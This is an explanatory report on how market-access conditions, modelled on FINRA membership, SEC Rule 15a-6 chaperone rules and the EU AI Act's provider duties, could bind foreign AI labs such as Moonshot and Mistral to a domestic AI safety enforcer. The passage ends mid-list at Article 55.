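# Using market access to bind foreign AI developers to a domestic enforcer

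## Foreign developers and the reach of an industry enforcer

A market-access condition is a rule that lets a firm serve a country's customers only if it meets stated requirements. Governments use such rules to reach companies whose offices, staff and assets are abroad. An American regulator cannot enter a Beijing office and ask for files, but Congress can set the terms on which a Beijing company sells to Americans. Airlines, drug makers and stockbrokers have faced such conditions for decades. In artificial intelligence, the conditions matter for frontier developers (or labs), the companies that build the most capable general models. Several of these are Chinese and one is French. American proposals of 2026 would make a body that the AI industry funds and helps to run responsible for safety rules. Whether such a body could bind a foreign lab depends on what "bind" means and on how the lab's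 models reach users.

### Where an industry body gets its power

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private, industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members under a government agency's supervision. The usual American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Its members are broker-dealers, firms in the business of trading securities such as stocks and bonds for customers or for themselves. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, supervises it. In its *2026 Industry Snapshot* (2026), FINRA describes itself as a private, not-for-profit membership body that is funded mainly by fees and is not part of the government. Thomas (2026), a Harvard law student, puts its membership at more than 3,000 firms and its budget at $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's, in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They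 Should Regulate Each Other*.

The U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations* requires FINRA to file proposed rules with the SEC, which publishes them for comment. The SEC then has 45 days, or 90 with an extension, to approve a rule, reject it or open formal proceedings, which must end within 240 days of publication. If the SEC misses a deadline, the rule counts as approved. Fee changes and some interpretations of existing rules take effect on filing, though the SEC can suspend them within 60 days.

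FINRA's staff also examine member firms and bring charges against them. Under the U.S. Code section *Registered securities associations*, penalties range from censure and fines to suspension and expulsion. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, then to a federal court.

The threat of expulsion gives FINRA's other powers their force. FINRA notes that it is the only self-regulatory organization of its type, so a broker-dealer that dislikes its rules has no rival body to join. In an analysis of the "FINRA for AI" idea, the Cato Institute points out that losing membership may mean leaving the industry for most broker-dealers. FINRA is a private body, but its rules work almost like law because Congress has closed most of the market to non-members.

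Thomas wants the same structure for AI and bases the argument on competition. A lab that spends longer on safety testing releases later and loses customers, so each lab cuts its testing for fear of falling behind the others. Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new releases because, it said, competitors were "blazing ahead". Thomas argues that compulsory membership would end this race because every lab would face the same standard. But that works only if the standard also covers the labs customers would otherwise switch to. Thomas would define membership by computing power, revenue and research spending, and does not discuss foreign labs.

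Suppose an SRO with only American members adopts a rule Thomas gives as an example, which requires extra tests for any model that scores above a threshold on a biological-risk benchmark. An American lab whose model crosses the threshold holds it back. A Chinese lab with a comparable model releases it, and Americans can use it that week. The American lab has lost sales, and the public has access to the dangerous capability anyway.

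How much this matters depends on how close foreign models are to American ones. Experts in AsiaOne's *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (2026) rated last summer's Chinese models nearly as intelligent as the leading American ones, though Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the evaluation platform Arena, said they still lagged across the full range of abilities. A lag of some months would let American labs spend a few extra weeks on testing without losing the lead. It protects them less from competition on price, which seems to drive much of the switching to Chinese models. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, for example, said it was moving to them to trim costs.

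### The foreign labs and their routes to users

The four Chinese companies that matter most in late 2026 are Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai, also known as Zhipu (GLM), Alibaba (Qwen) and DeepSeek. Each launched or previewed a major model between April and July. The main lab outside China and the United States is Mistral, in France. When it introduced Mistral Large 4 in October 2026, it described the model as well ahead of any other open-weight model from America or Europe.

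An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. The weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how the model responds. Users can reach a closed model only through its developer's service or a licensed host, meaning a cloud company or reseller that runs the model for customers. Most Chinese models are open-weight (news reports often call them "open-source"), while the frontier models of Anthropic and OpenAI are closed.

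A lab can serve foreign users through its own hosted service. Moonshot, for example, sells subscriptions to its app, and demand was so heavy after the July launch of its Kimi K3 model that the company temporarily stopped taking new subscribers. A lab that serves users this way takes its customers' money, processes their requests on its machines, and can cut them off.

Another company can also host a developer's models. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, is the clearest case. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026) lists models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and MiniMax, all of which AWS runs for its own customers. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds 18 fully managed open weight models* (2025) lists Mistral's models alongside Chinese ones. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), AWS does not share customers' prompts or the model's answers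 with the model's developer. Moonshot may therefore know little about how Americans use Kimi on Amazon's servers.

Until recently it may not have earned much from them either. In August 2026, Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from K3 services. China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, said such a deal could be the first big one between a Chinese AI firm and a major American cloud. On September 21, 吕 (2026) reported in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (*Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地*) that Amazon's platform now carried K3, under an arrangement that pays Moonshot according to use.

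A company that downloads a model's weights can run the model on its own machines without continuing service from anyone else. The lab might not know who the user is, and it cannot turn the copy off.

Developers often offer the same model through more than one channel. Mistral offered Large 4 through its own API on October 6 and released the weights later that month for customers to host themselves. K3 is available through Moonshot's service, through Amazon and as open weights. A rule that covers only one channel can leave the same model easily available through another.

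### The parts of a market-access condition

Any market-access condition has four parts: a trigger, a duty, a party that carries the duty, and a sanction.

The trigger is the act that brings a foreign firm under the rule, such as soliciting a customer or placing a model on the market. It need not depend on the firm's nationality. FINRA's *By-Laws of the Corporation* base eligibility for membership on being a registered firm that regularly does securities business in the United States, wherever its owners live. For AI, the wording of the trigger determines which forms of distribution the rule covers. A rule triggered by taking payment from American users would cover Moonshot's subscriptions but not a free download, while one triggered by making a model available to Americans by any means would cover both.

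The duty is what the firm must then do. A light duty might be to name a contact person or publish a safety policy. A heavy one might be to submit each model for testing before release, open its records to examiners, pay fees and join the SRO.

Lawmakers can place the duty on the foreign lab, on an agent the lab appoints, or on the host that runs the model, even if a different firm's conduct triggered it. The choice matters most when the lab does not respond to the enforcer's notices.

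*Governing AI Without Agencies*, a law article on AI self-regulation, lists membership, certification and market access as the levers an SRO can use to punish firms. All three work by excluding a firm that refuses to comply, and in the United States a private body probably cannot do that entirely on its own authority. The Cato Institute recounts that, in a case between Alpine Securities and FINRA, a federal appeals court concluded at an early stage that FINRA likely could not use a fast-track process to expel a member before the SEC had reviewed the merits. Exclusion also hurts a foreign developer only if it has American business to lose. Moonshot would lose its American subscribers and its share of Amazon's revenue, while a lab that only posted free weights would lose very little.

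### Four relations to an enforcer

Whether a foreign lab "could be made to join" an AI regulator depends on which of four arrangements is meant.

Voting membership would bind a foreign developer most fully to an industry enforcer. A firm that applies to FINRA signs an agreement to obey its rules, accept its sanctions and pay its dues. In return, the firm appoints an executive to vote on its behalf. Congress requires that members have fair representation in choosing the directors, and according to a Federal Register notice (2008), member firms elected seven of the ten governors who then came from the industry. A legislature cannot force a company in Hangzhou to sign such an agreement, but it can make signing a condition of entering its market.

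The American side must also consent to a foreign developer's membership. FINRA must turn away any firm that has not registered as a broker or dealer, and the SEC can order it to refuse a registered firm with a disqualifying record. An AI regulator might want a similar power, because each vote counts for more in a small body. FINRA has thousands of members, while Thomas expects an AI SRO to have perhaps a dozen. Thomas would give each member a board seat and let lab staff sit on the committees that write audit rules. If Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral all joined, they would hold five industry seats on the board of the body that writes American safety rules, and Congress may well want them to follow those rules without having a vote.

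A FINRA member may also resign at any time, though the resignation does not take effect while the firm owes money or faces a complaint. For two years after the resignation, FINRA can still bring charges over the firm's earlier conduct. That power would probably be of little use against a lab that has left the country and has no assets there.

A firm can be bound by an enforcer's rules without having a vote. Individual stockbrokers, for example, sign the same promise to obey FINRA's rules and sanctions, but only member firms vote. Congress could impose the obligation on foreign labs by law, without requiring membership. The difficulty would then be constitutional. Courts have accepted private bodies in regulation where public officials keep the final say, and the Cato Institute argues that the need for government control grows with a private body's power over unwilling parties. A foreign lab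 with no seat and no vote is clearly an unwilling party, so the supervising agency would need a larger role, at least in approving the rules and reviewing the penalties.

A foreign lab can also act through a local intermediary without joining the enforcer itself. American securities law lets an unregistered foreign broker deal with US institutions through a chaperone, a US-registered broker-dealer that takes on set duties. Under the EU's AI Act, a foreign developer appoints in writing an authorised representative, a person or firm in the EU that deals with regulators on its behalf. For AI models in America, the obvious candidate is the company that hosts the model. Amazon is subject to American law, so Congress could require it to join a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) or to refuse models that the SRO has not cleared. Amazon could test Moonshot's K3 before offering it, watch for misuse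 and drop the model if necessary. But it could not report first-hand how Moonshot had trained K3 or what Moonshot's tests had found, and it could not control Moonshot's own app or copies of K3 on other people's machines.

The last option is reciprocity, in which the enforcer accepts another country's approval of a firm or model in place of its own. The lab would answer to its home regulator, so forcing it to join the enforcer would make no sense, and governments would decide whether to accept each other's supervision. This is conceivable for Mistral, because the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models and an American agency might come to accept its findings. It would be harder for the Chinese labs, because the agency would have to rely on Chinese officials' word about Chinese models, and relations are poor. In July 2026 the Trump administration accused Moonshot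 of covertly using an Anthropic model to build K3, while Beijing called the wider charge that Chinese labs copy American models "groundless".

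## When a foreign broker must register in the United States, and when it need not

American securities law has dealt with foreign brokers for decades. It lets them become members or use a local intermediary, and the SEC has twice considered reciprocity. The duty to register comes from Congress, in the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. SEC Rule 15a-6, which people often describe as the source of that duty, instead lists the conditions under which the SEC lets a foreign firm deal with Americans without registering.

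In the 1980s, the industry and the SEC argued over whether Rule 15a-6 should describe qualifying foreign brokers as exempt from registration or as not subject to it. Mayer Brown's *Considerations for Broker-Dealers under Rule 15a-6* (2020), a law firm's collection of the main documents, reprints the SEC's July 1989 release adopting the rule. One draft had stated that a qualifying foreign broker "is not subject to" registration. Several commenters preferred that phrase because "exemption" implied that such brokers would otherwise have to register. The SEC chose "exemption" anyway because, in its view, many of the activities plainly would require registration without one. A foreign broker that fails to meet a condition therefore can't argue that the law never applied to it, and it is an unregistered broker unless another exemption applies.

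### From registration to FINRA membership

Section 15(a) of the Exchange Act forbids a broker or dealer that has not registered with the SEC to use the mail or any other means of interstate commerce to carry out securities trades, or to induce or try to induce them. A few instruments, such as commercial paper, are exempt. The Act defines interstate commerce to include communication between a foreign country and any American state, so a phone call from London to Ohio about a trade meets this condition. The definitions of broker and dealer do not depend on nationality. They exclude banks that American authorities supervise, but a foreign bank that sells securities to Americans from abroad counts as a broker or dealer.

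Section 15(b)(8) requires registered firms to belong to an SRO. Under the text of the Act on govinfo, the federal government's publications site, an SEC order granting registration takes effect only when the firm has joined a registered securities association, or a stock exchange if it trades solely there, unless the SEC has exempted it. For nearly every firm, that association is FINRA. Lander (2026), in *Rule 15a-6 of the Securities Exchange Act*, a practitioner's guide for foreign firms, describes SEC registration and FINRA membership as a single package that anyone doing brokerage in the United States must have.

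Besides paying FINRA's dues, a registered firm must hold enough capital to operate safely, employ staff who meet the SRO's qualification standards, and keep records and file reports in the form the SEC requires. It must also join the Securities Investor Protection Corporation, which protects the customers of failed brokers. The SEC can discipline the firm and bar people with bad disciplinary records from working there.

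### How far the duty reaches abroad

The SEC applies section 15(a) by territory. A broker that physically operates in the United States must register even if all its customers are foreign, while an American firm that sells entirely abroad need not. Most foreign firms that encounter the rule operate from abroad and telephone or write to people in the United States. The SEC requires them to register too if the aim of the contact is to bring about a trade.

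Some commenters thought this went too far. The College Retirement Equities Fund (a large American pension investor), the Australian bank Westpac and the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton pointed to a clause of the Exchange Act that excludes business done "without the jurisdiction of the United States". They argued that this clause should cover a broker that never leaves its own country, even if it calls American institutions. The SEC answered in the 1989 release that selling aimed at investors in the United States falls within US jurisdiction even if the salesperson stays abroad.

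Foreign firms object more to the SEC's practice of treating a company as one unit. A London broker that opens a New York branch brings its entire worldwide business under American rules, which Lander explains is why registering is generally impractical for a foreign firm. If the broker sets up a separate American subsidiary instead, only the subsidiary registers.

Many foreign groups have chosen to register a subsidiary. In 1973, about 28 registered American broker-dealers had foreign parents, not counting Canadian ones. By 1987, 179 had foreign brokers or banks as affiliates. FINRA therefore has foreign-owned members, but the member is usually an American company that the foreign firm created in order to join, rather than the foreign firm itself.

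### What counts as soliciting

Whether a foreign broker must register depends largely on whether it solicited the customer or the customer approached it first. The SEC defines solicitation as "any affirmative effort by a broker or dealer intended to induce transactional business". This includes calling a customer to encourage trades, advertising in a newspaper that circulates generally in the United States, and recommending a share in the expectation that the customer will buy it through the broker. It also includes seminars for American investors, even if a registered American firm hosts them.

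Thirteen commenters asked for a narrower reading of solicitation. The fund manager Fidelity, for example, thought that visiting the United States to introduce itself, or to explain a change in its home country's regulations, should not count as solicitation by a foreign broker. The SEC refused, because section 15(a) covers attempts to induce a trade whether or not they succeed. It also declined to define solicitation in the rule, preferring to let its staff judge case by case.

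A dealer who publishes a price is inviting people to trade at it, so the SEC made a finer distinction for price quotations. It allowed an outside service, such as a foreign exchange or a data vendor, to show foreign dealers' prices to Americans if the service distributed them mainly abroad and Americans couldn't trade through it. But a dealer that sends prices to American investors over its own private system is soliciting them.

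In practice, the internet widened the definition of solicitation. The SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Rule 15a-6 and Foreign Broker-Dealers* (2013), staff answers without the force of a rule, cites the SEC's 1998 position that a securities firm's website is typically a solicitation. An order that an American places through the site therefore counts as solicited, even if the American found the site alone. The staff made one narrow exception. A foreign broker that runs a foreign company's employee share plan may give the company's American employees a password-protected site to manage their plan shares, provided neither that site nor the broker's main site links to the other.

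### Trades that the customer starts

Rule 15a-6 has four exemptions, but only the one for unsolicited trades lets a foreign broker serve an ordinary member of the public who lives in the United States. If an American seeks out a foreign broker and asks it to buy a share, the broker may do so without registering.

The SEC gave two reasons for exempting foreign brokers that only fill unsolicited orders from Americans. An investor who goes abroad for a broker has little reason to expect American protection. And if one unsolicited order could force a broker to register, foreign brokers might refuse to deal with Americans at all.

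A broker can rely on the exemption more than once for the same client. It can send the client trade confirmations, account statements and any papers its home law requires, but it can't include advertising with them. If the trades become frequent, the SEC staff will see them as a sign that the broker has "an ongoing securities business relationship" with the client, which is a form of solicitation. The staff reasons that someone who trades regularly through a firm might reasonably expect American law to protect them.

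This makes the exemption a poor basis for a business. The SEC's *Exemption of Certain Foreign Brokers or Dealers* (2008), a proposal to amend the rule, says the exemption would typically not support ongoing work in the United States, because such work nearly always involves some soliciting. McCarter & English's *Foreign Brokers Doing Business in the United States*, another law firm's note, reports that few brokers rely on the exemption and that the Exchange Act may let customers cancel trades they made through a broker that should have registered. A client whose shares have fallen therefore has a reason to claim that the broker called first and to try to cancel the trade.

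### Research reports

Brokers often give research away in the hope that readers will trade through them, so the SEC regards sending it to Americans as possible solicitation. The research exemption lets a foreign broker send reports directly to a "major U.S. institutional investor" and carry out the resulting trades. The rule originally defined such an investor as an institution with more than $100 million in assets, or a registered investment adviser managing more than that amount.

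The conditions stop the broker from turning the report into a sales campaign. The report must not recommend using that broker, and the broker must not follow it up with a call. The broker and the investor must not have any understanding that the investor will pay for the research by sending trades to the broker (a "soft-dollar" arrangement). A broker that already has a chaperone must put the resulting trades through it.

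The SEC kept a stricter position for everyone else. A registered American firm must distribute the report, state prominently on it that the firm accepts responsibility for the contents, and handle any resulting trades. The American firm need not redo the analysis. If nothing looks suspect, it can check that the report is consistent with public information about the company.

### Dealing with institutions through a chaperone

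A foreign broker that wants to call and pitch to American clients will normally need the chaperone exemption. It covers two classes of client, which differ mostly in how closely the chaperone must watch.

"U.S. institutional investors" include registered investment funds, banks and insurance companies of any size, along with employee benefit plans, charities and certain trusts that have at least $5 million. (Lander gives $10 million for benefit plans, but the SEC's 2008 proposal describes the existing threshold as $5 million.) "Major" institutional investors are those with more than $100 million. In 1997 the SEC's staff widened the major class in a no-action letter, in which staff state that they will not recommend enforcement against described conduct. The class now covers any entity, including an ordinary company or partnership, that owns or controls more than $100 million in financial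 assets. Since 2014 the staff have also included any entity whose owners are all major investors.

Individuals are in neither class, however rich they are.

The SEC chose $100 million because an institution of that size was more likely to have dealt in foreign markets and to know which foreign brokers were reliable. Such an institution could also demand to see a broker's finances. Fifteen commenters thought that these investors needed no chaperone. The SEC disagreed, reasoning that a sophisticated client can judge a salesperson but can do little to stop a broker's collapse from spreading to other firms. It cited the government securities market, where nearly all the traders were institutions. Weak regulation of the dealers had contributed to a run on savings institutions and the temporary closing of 71 of them, and Congress had acted in 1986 to regulate that market.

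The foreign broker may negotiate the terms of a trade with the client. If foreign shares change hands on a foreign exchange, it may execute the trade there as well. The registered chaperone is responsible for almost everything else:

- It records the trade on its own books as if the client were its own, and keeps the records in an American office where the SEC can inspect them.
- It issues the confirmations and account statements. The foreign broker can print and mail them, but the chaperone remains responsible for their contents.
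- It arranges any credit the client needs to buy the securities, and receives, delivers and safeguards the client's money and securities. Staff later allowed some direct transfers between the foreign broker and the client.
- It keeps the minimum net capital, meaning the cushion of liquid assets a broker must hold. The SEC staff put the figure at $250,000, or $5,000 if another registered broker has agreed in writing to carry the financial responsibility. The lower figure also applies if the foreign firm only advises on company acquisitions or private placements.
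- It checks the background of each foreign salesperson who deals with American clients, including any penalties from foreign regulators, and must rule out anyone whose record would disqualify them in the United States.
- It obtains written consent to service of process from the foreign firm and each of those salespeople. The SEC or an SRO can then start a case against them by delivering the papers to the chaperone.

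The word "chaperone" comes from the American firm's further duty to be present when the foreign broker talks to clients. Under the 1989 rule, someone from the American firm had to join every call with an institution below the $100 million line and accompany the foreign salesperson on every visit. The staff relaxed this in 1997. Foreign salespeople can now call the smaller institutions alone when the New York Stock Exchange is closed, as long as they take orders only for foreign securities. They can also visit major investors alone on up to 30 days a year, provided they accept no orders while in the country. The limit applies to each salesperson, but the staff warn firms not to rotate people through New York to create what is effectively an office there.

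The draft rule did not make clear whether the chaperone had to be the foreign broker's own affiliate, and smaller firms complained about the expense of setting up an affiliate. The final rule, adopted in 1989, lets foreign brokers hire any registered broker-dealer as the chaperone. Banks also asked to act as chaperones, but the SEC refused because it had no power to examine or discipline them.

The foreign firm must give the SEC whatever documents and testimony the agency requests about the chaperoned trades, and help it obtain evidence from other people, wherever they are. Some countries forbid such disclosure through bank-secrecy or "blocking" laws. A firm in one of those countries keeps its exemption if it has made its best efforts to comply, which include asking its government, and where necessary its customers, for permission. But the SEC can then, after notice and a hearing, withdraw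 the exemption for future business, even for a whole class of brokers from that country. Firms uninvolved in the original dispute could lose their American clients because of their government's secrecy law, which gives them a reason to lobby against that law.

### Counterparties on the SEC's list

Foreign brokers can deal with some parties without a chaperone, even if they solicit the business. These parties include registered American broker-dealers and banks acting as brokers or dealers, which can protect themselves and already answer to American regulators. The foreign broker can't use these firms to reach their customers, though. And if it controls an American affiliate's daily trading closely enough, the SEC may treat the foreign broker itself as a dealer in the United States.

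The list also covers the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank's main lending arm, and three regional development banks, and their agencies, affiliates and pension funds.

The remaining entries concern people with weak ties to the United States or its territory. A foreign broker can keep serving an existing foreign client who is in the United States temporarily. Outside the United States, it can deal with the foreign branches of American companies and with Americans living abroad, but it must not target its selling at identifiable groups of these expatriates, such as soldiers or embassy staff.

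Mayer Brown's *Non-U.S. Broker-Dealers* (2020) notes one later amendment to this part of the rule, which updated its wording on banks to match a change in the statute.

### A London broker and three American clients

Suppose a London broker with no American office wants to sell Polish bank shares to a dentist in Ohio, a company pension plan with $40 million and an investment fund with $2 billion.

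| Client | The client makes contact unprompted | The broker makes contact first |
|---|---|---|
| Dentist in Ohio | Exempt, as long as the trades stay unsolicited | The broker must register and join FINRA, or leave the client to a registered affiliate |
| Pension plan, $40 million | Exempt on the same terms | Exempt with a chaperone, who joins calls during New York trading hours and attends meetings |
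| Investment fund, $2 billion | Exempt on the same terms | Exempt with a chaperone, who handles the trades but can stay off the calls |

If an American dentist reads about a Polish bank, finds a London firm's number and calls with an order, the firm can fill it without registering, and can fill another a few months later. If the dentist orders through the firm's website or starts trading every week, the exemption for unsolicited orders is in doubt. If a salesperson calls the dentist first, the firm can't avoid registering by using a US-registered broker as a chaperone, because the chaperone exemption doesn't cover individuals.

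Whether the chaperone must join a call to the pension plan depends on the time of day. A salesperson who calls from London at 1 p.m. reaches the plan's manager at about 8 a.m. in New York, before the exchange opens, and can discuss Polish shares without the chaperone. Two hours later the exchange is open, and someone from the chaperone has to be on the line. The chaperone books any resulting trade in either case.

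The salesperson can call the $2 billion fund at any hour and visit its managers in the United States within the 30-day limit, both without a chaperone. The broker can also email the fund its research on Polish banks and, if it has no chaperone, handle the resulting orders itself. It can't send the same report directly to the dentist or the pension plan.

A broker that meets every condition is exempt only from federal broker registration. The SEC's bans on fraud still apply. State securities laws may also apply, and the SEC can't exempt anyone from them. Giving investment advice can require a separate registration.

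### Recognition of foreign regulators, and the 2008 proposal

Many in the industry wanted the SEC to go further and accept a broker's home regulation in place of its own. Seventeen commenters favoured some form of this in 1988. On the day it adopted Rule 15a-6, the SEC also asked for comment on how such recognition might work, in a concept release, a document that seeks views on an idea before a rule is proposed. It had already said it would want the other country's broker regulation to be comparable to and compatible with the American system, with thorough enforcement and ready cooperation between the two regulators. The SEC feared that recognition without these conditions would leave American investors with less protection.

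The idea returned almost twenty years later. *SEC Moves Forward with Mutual Recognition Framework* (Hamilton, 2008) reported that the SEC would explore initial agreements in which it and a foreign regulator each assessed whether the other's regime was comparable.

In June 2008 the SEC also proposed to loosen Rule 15a-6. The proposal would have replaced the two classes of institution with "qualified investors", a category Congress had already defined for certain bank dealings. A company would have qualified with $25 million in investments instead of $100 million in assets. An individual with $25 million in investments would also have qualified, opening the research and chaperone exemptions to private clients for the first time. The SEC argued that better communications had given more investors the knowledge to judge a foreign broker. The proposal would also have reduced the chaperone's role.

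The proposal looked easier to achieve than mutual recognition. The Canadian trade newspaper Investment Executive noted that the commissioners had voted unanimously to publish it, and that it needed neither reciprocity nor cooperation from any foreign regulator. Comments closed on September 8, 2008, a week before Lehman Brothers failed, which probably hurt the proposal's chances. Carter Ledyard & Milburn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Rule 15a-6 for Non-U.S. Broker-Dealers* (2009) still described it as a proposal the following February.

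The SEC never adopted it. Lander's guide, from April 2026, still lists the $100 million threshold and the old classes of institution, and none of the exemptions it describes depends on the quality of a broker's home regulator. Changes since the 1990s have come mainly through staff letters and answers, which the staff can revise without a vote of the commissioners.

There was no new policy in 2025 either. The SEC's *Supporting Statement Rule 15a-6* (2025) is part of the routine process by which federal agencies renew permission for the paperwork their rules require. PolicyRisk's *SEC Requests Extension of Foreign Broker Rule 15a-6* (2025) puts the burden at about $1 million a year across some 2,000 American broker-dealers, or roughly $500 each. That estimate covers only the paperwork, not the capital and staff a working chaperone needs. In mid-August 2026, eCFR's *Exemption of certain foreign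 brokers or dealers*, the government's continuously updated online text, still framed the rule as an exemption from section 15(a).

### What happens to brokers that do neither

A foreign broker that neither registers nor meets an exemption violates section 15(a), and in the SEC's view the violation continues until the broker stops its non-exempt American business. A broker doesn't lose its exemptions for other business because of a lapse in one transaction, but if it repeatedly mixes exempt and non-exempt dealings, it can be in violation for the whole period.

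The SEC's best-known cases have ended in settlements. In November 2012 four Indian firms, Ambit Capital, Edelweiss Financial Services, JM Financial Institutional Securities and Motilal Oswal Securities, agreed to pay a total of a little over $1.8 million. Between them, the firms had sponsored conferences in the United States, sent staff there to meet investors, and traded Indian securities for American clients. A chaperone could have made much of this lawful where the clients were institutions.

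The Swiss cases of 2014 were larger. Credit Suisse agreed in February to pay $196 million and admitted that it had served Americans without registering. It had held as many as 8,500 American accounts and earned about $82 million in fees from them. HSBC's Swiss private bank made a similar admission in November and paid $12.5 million, on fees of about $5.7 million from up to 368 accounts. Bankers from both banks had travelled to the United States to see clients. Both banks had also given investment advice without registering as advisers, so the payments weren't for unregistered brokerage alone. Still, each bank paid more than twice what it had earned in fees. At that rate, a firm that expects the SEC to catch it and can't avoid paying would lose money by breaking the rules.

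### How much the local member answers for

A foreign broker that solicits American clients must become a full member of FINRA unless an exemption applies, but in practice the foreign firm itself seldom joins. The law firm Proskauer wrote to the SEC about the 2008 proposal on behalf of a group of non-American dealers. All of them did their American business through a registered broker, either an affiliate set up mainly for that purpose or an unrelated firm they had hired. McCarter & English also describe the chaperone exemption as the more common choice.

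FINRA therefore has mostly indirect power over these dealers. It can examine the chaperone's records of their trades and punish the chaperone for failing in its duties. It can't expel a London broker that never joined FINRA, although the broker's consent to service of process makes it easier to bring a case.

Some foreign brokers employ salespeople jointly with their registered American affiliate so that those salespeople can deal freely with Americans. Lander warns that the foreign office where they work will probably count as a FINRA branch, which needs a qualified supervisor on site and must undergo regular inspections. An American SRO can thus end up overseeing an office in London because the firm wanted American business enough to accept the oversight.

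The SEC first expected the American chaperone to have procedures to make sure the foreign broker followed American requirements. Industry commenters objected that a chaperone in New York had neither the information nor the control to supervise traders at another company in another time zone. The SEC accepted part of this objection and dropped the expectation. The chaperone must still review the trades that pass through it for signs of wrongdoing, and may itself break the law if it ignores those signs. It doesn't have to vouch for the rest of the foreign firm's business, most of which it never sees.

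## What the EU AI Act requires of developers outside the EU

The EU's AI Act also sets conditions for foreign firms that serve local customers, but it covers foreign AI developers more readily than American securities law covers foreign brokers. A foreign broker can stay unregistered by waiting for Americans to call, or by dealing only with institutions through a chaperone. The AI Act has no exemption for serving customers who make contact first, or for serving large or expert customers. Its requirements depend on the model and are much heavier for models trained with a very large amount of computation.

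### Placing a model on the market

Article 2 applies the Act to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. Article 3 defines the terms, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets them. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

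A provider is whoever develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use there "in the course of a commercial activity", whether for payment or free, so a company that gives a model away as part of its business is covered.

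Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists some ways to place a model on the market: software libraries, direct downloads, physical copies and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's machines. A European Commission question-and-answer page adds cloud services and integration into applications.

The trigger therefore covers all the main ways a lab like Moonshot reaches users: its own subscriptions, another company's cloud, and downloadable weights. The duties generally stay with the lab when it uses another company's cloud. The law firm Paul, Weiss, summarising the guidelines, notes that a developer is still the provider if it uses a third party's hosting to place its model on the EU market. Amazon would not take over Moonshot's duties merely by running K3 for German customers.

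Unlike the SEC's test of solicitation, these definitions do not depend on who made the first contact. A lab that sells API access to a German engineer has supplied its model for use on the EU market, even if the engineer found the website independently and the lab has never advertised in Europe. It's less clear how the Commission would treat a service built for another country that happened to gain one German user. The guidelines leave such questions to case-by-case assessment.

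The AI Act also attaches its duties to the model, so a developer takes on all of them with its first European customer. Rule 15a-6, by contrast, exempts a broker client by client.

A company can become a provider without giving anyone else access to its model. The Commission treats a model as placed on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. Under this reading, an overseas insurer that trained its own general-purpose model and used it to decide French customers' claims could be a provider.

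### Models inside other companies' products

A lab can also come under the Act because of what its customers do. Suppose a Korean lab licenses a model to a software company in Singapore, which builds it into a translation tool and sells the tool in Spain. The Singapore company has placed an AI system on the EU market, and the Act has separate rules for AI systems. But the Korean lab, which may never have dealt with anyone in Europe, usually remains the provider of the model inside the tool. The lab can avoid this by clearly ruling out distribution in the EU. If the Singapore company then sells the tool there anyway, it becomes the model's provider.

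A lab that licenses its model widely has less control over where the model ends up than a broker has over whether to solicit Americans. This gives the lab a reason to write territorial limits into its contracts.

The same division of responsibility applies to products made in Europe. 虎嗅网's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports that the German company Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen into software that manages products from design to disposal. Siemens is responsible for the software and Alibaba for the model.

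A customer that modifies a model can become a provider too. The Commission's rule of thumb is that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Even then, the customer's duties cover only the modification. Most companies that adapt a foreign model for their own use will fall far below the one-third threshold, so the foreign lab will remain the only provider.

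### What every provider must do

The provider rules apply only to general-purpose models. Under the Commission's indicative test, a model is general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training, and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about that much computation to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data, so every frontier model easily passes. Because the test is only indicative, a system that used 10^24 FLOP to learn to transcribe speech, and can do nothing else, is not general-purpose.

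Article 53 gives every provider of a general-purpose model four main duties. The first is to write technical documentation and keep it up to date. The documentation must cover the model's architecture, training, testing, data, computing resources and energy consumption. The provider does not publish it, but must give it to the AI Office on request.

The lab must also write a second set of documents for companies that want to build the model into their own systems. These cover the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical requirements and sources of training data. The lab must give them to these companies without waiting for the AI Office to ask, because the companies need them to meet their own duties under the Act.

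The third duty is to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect notices from rights holders who do not want their work used. Recital 106 applies this duty to every provider on the EU market, wherever the copying for training took place, so that no lab gains an advantage from looser copyright rules in its home country.

Finally, the lab must publish a summary of the content it used for training. The Commission's template requires a large developer to list the top 10% of the internet domains it scraped, measured by the amount of content it took from each. The lab must publish the summary by the time the model reaches the EU market and, if training continues, update it at least every six months.

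These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, though models on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed and simplified other parts of the Act but left these duties unchanged. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of them.

### Added duties for the most advanced models

The Act places further duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely enough to affect the EU market, public health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act presumes a model carries this risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the Commission's rough threshold for a general-purpose model.

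Under Article 55, the provider must:

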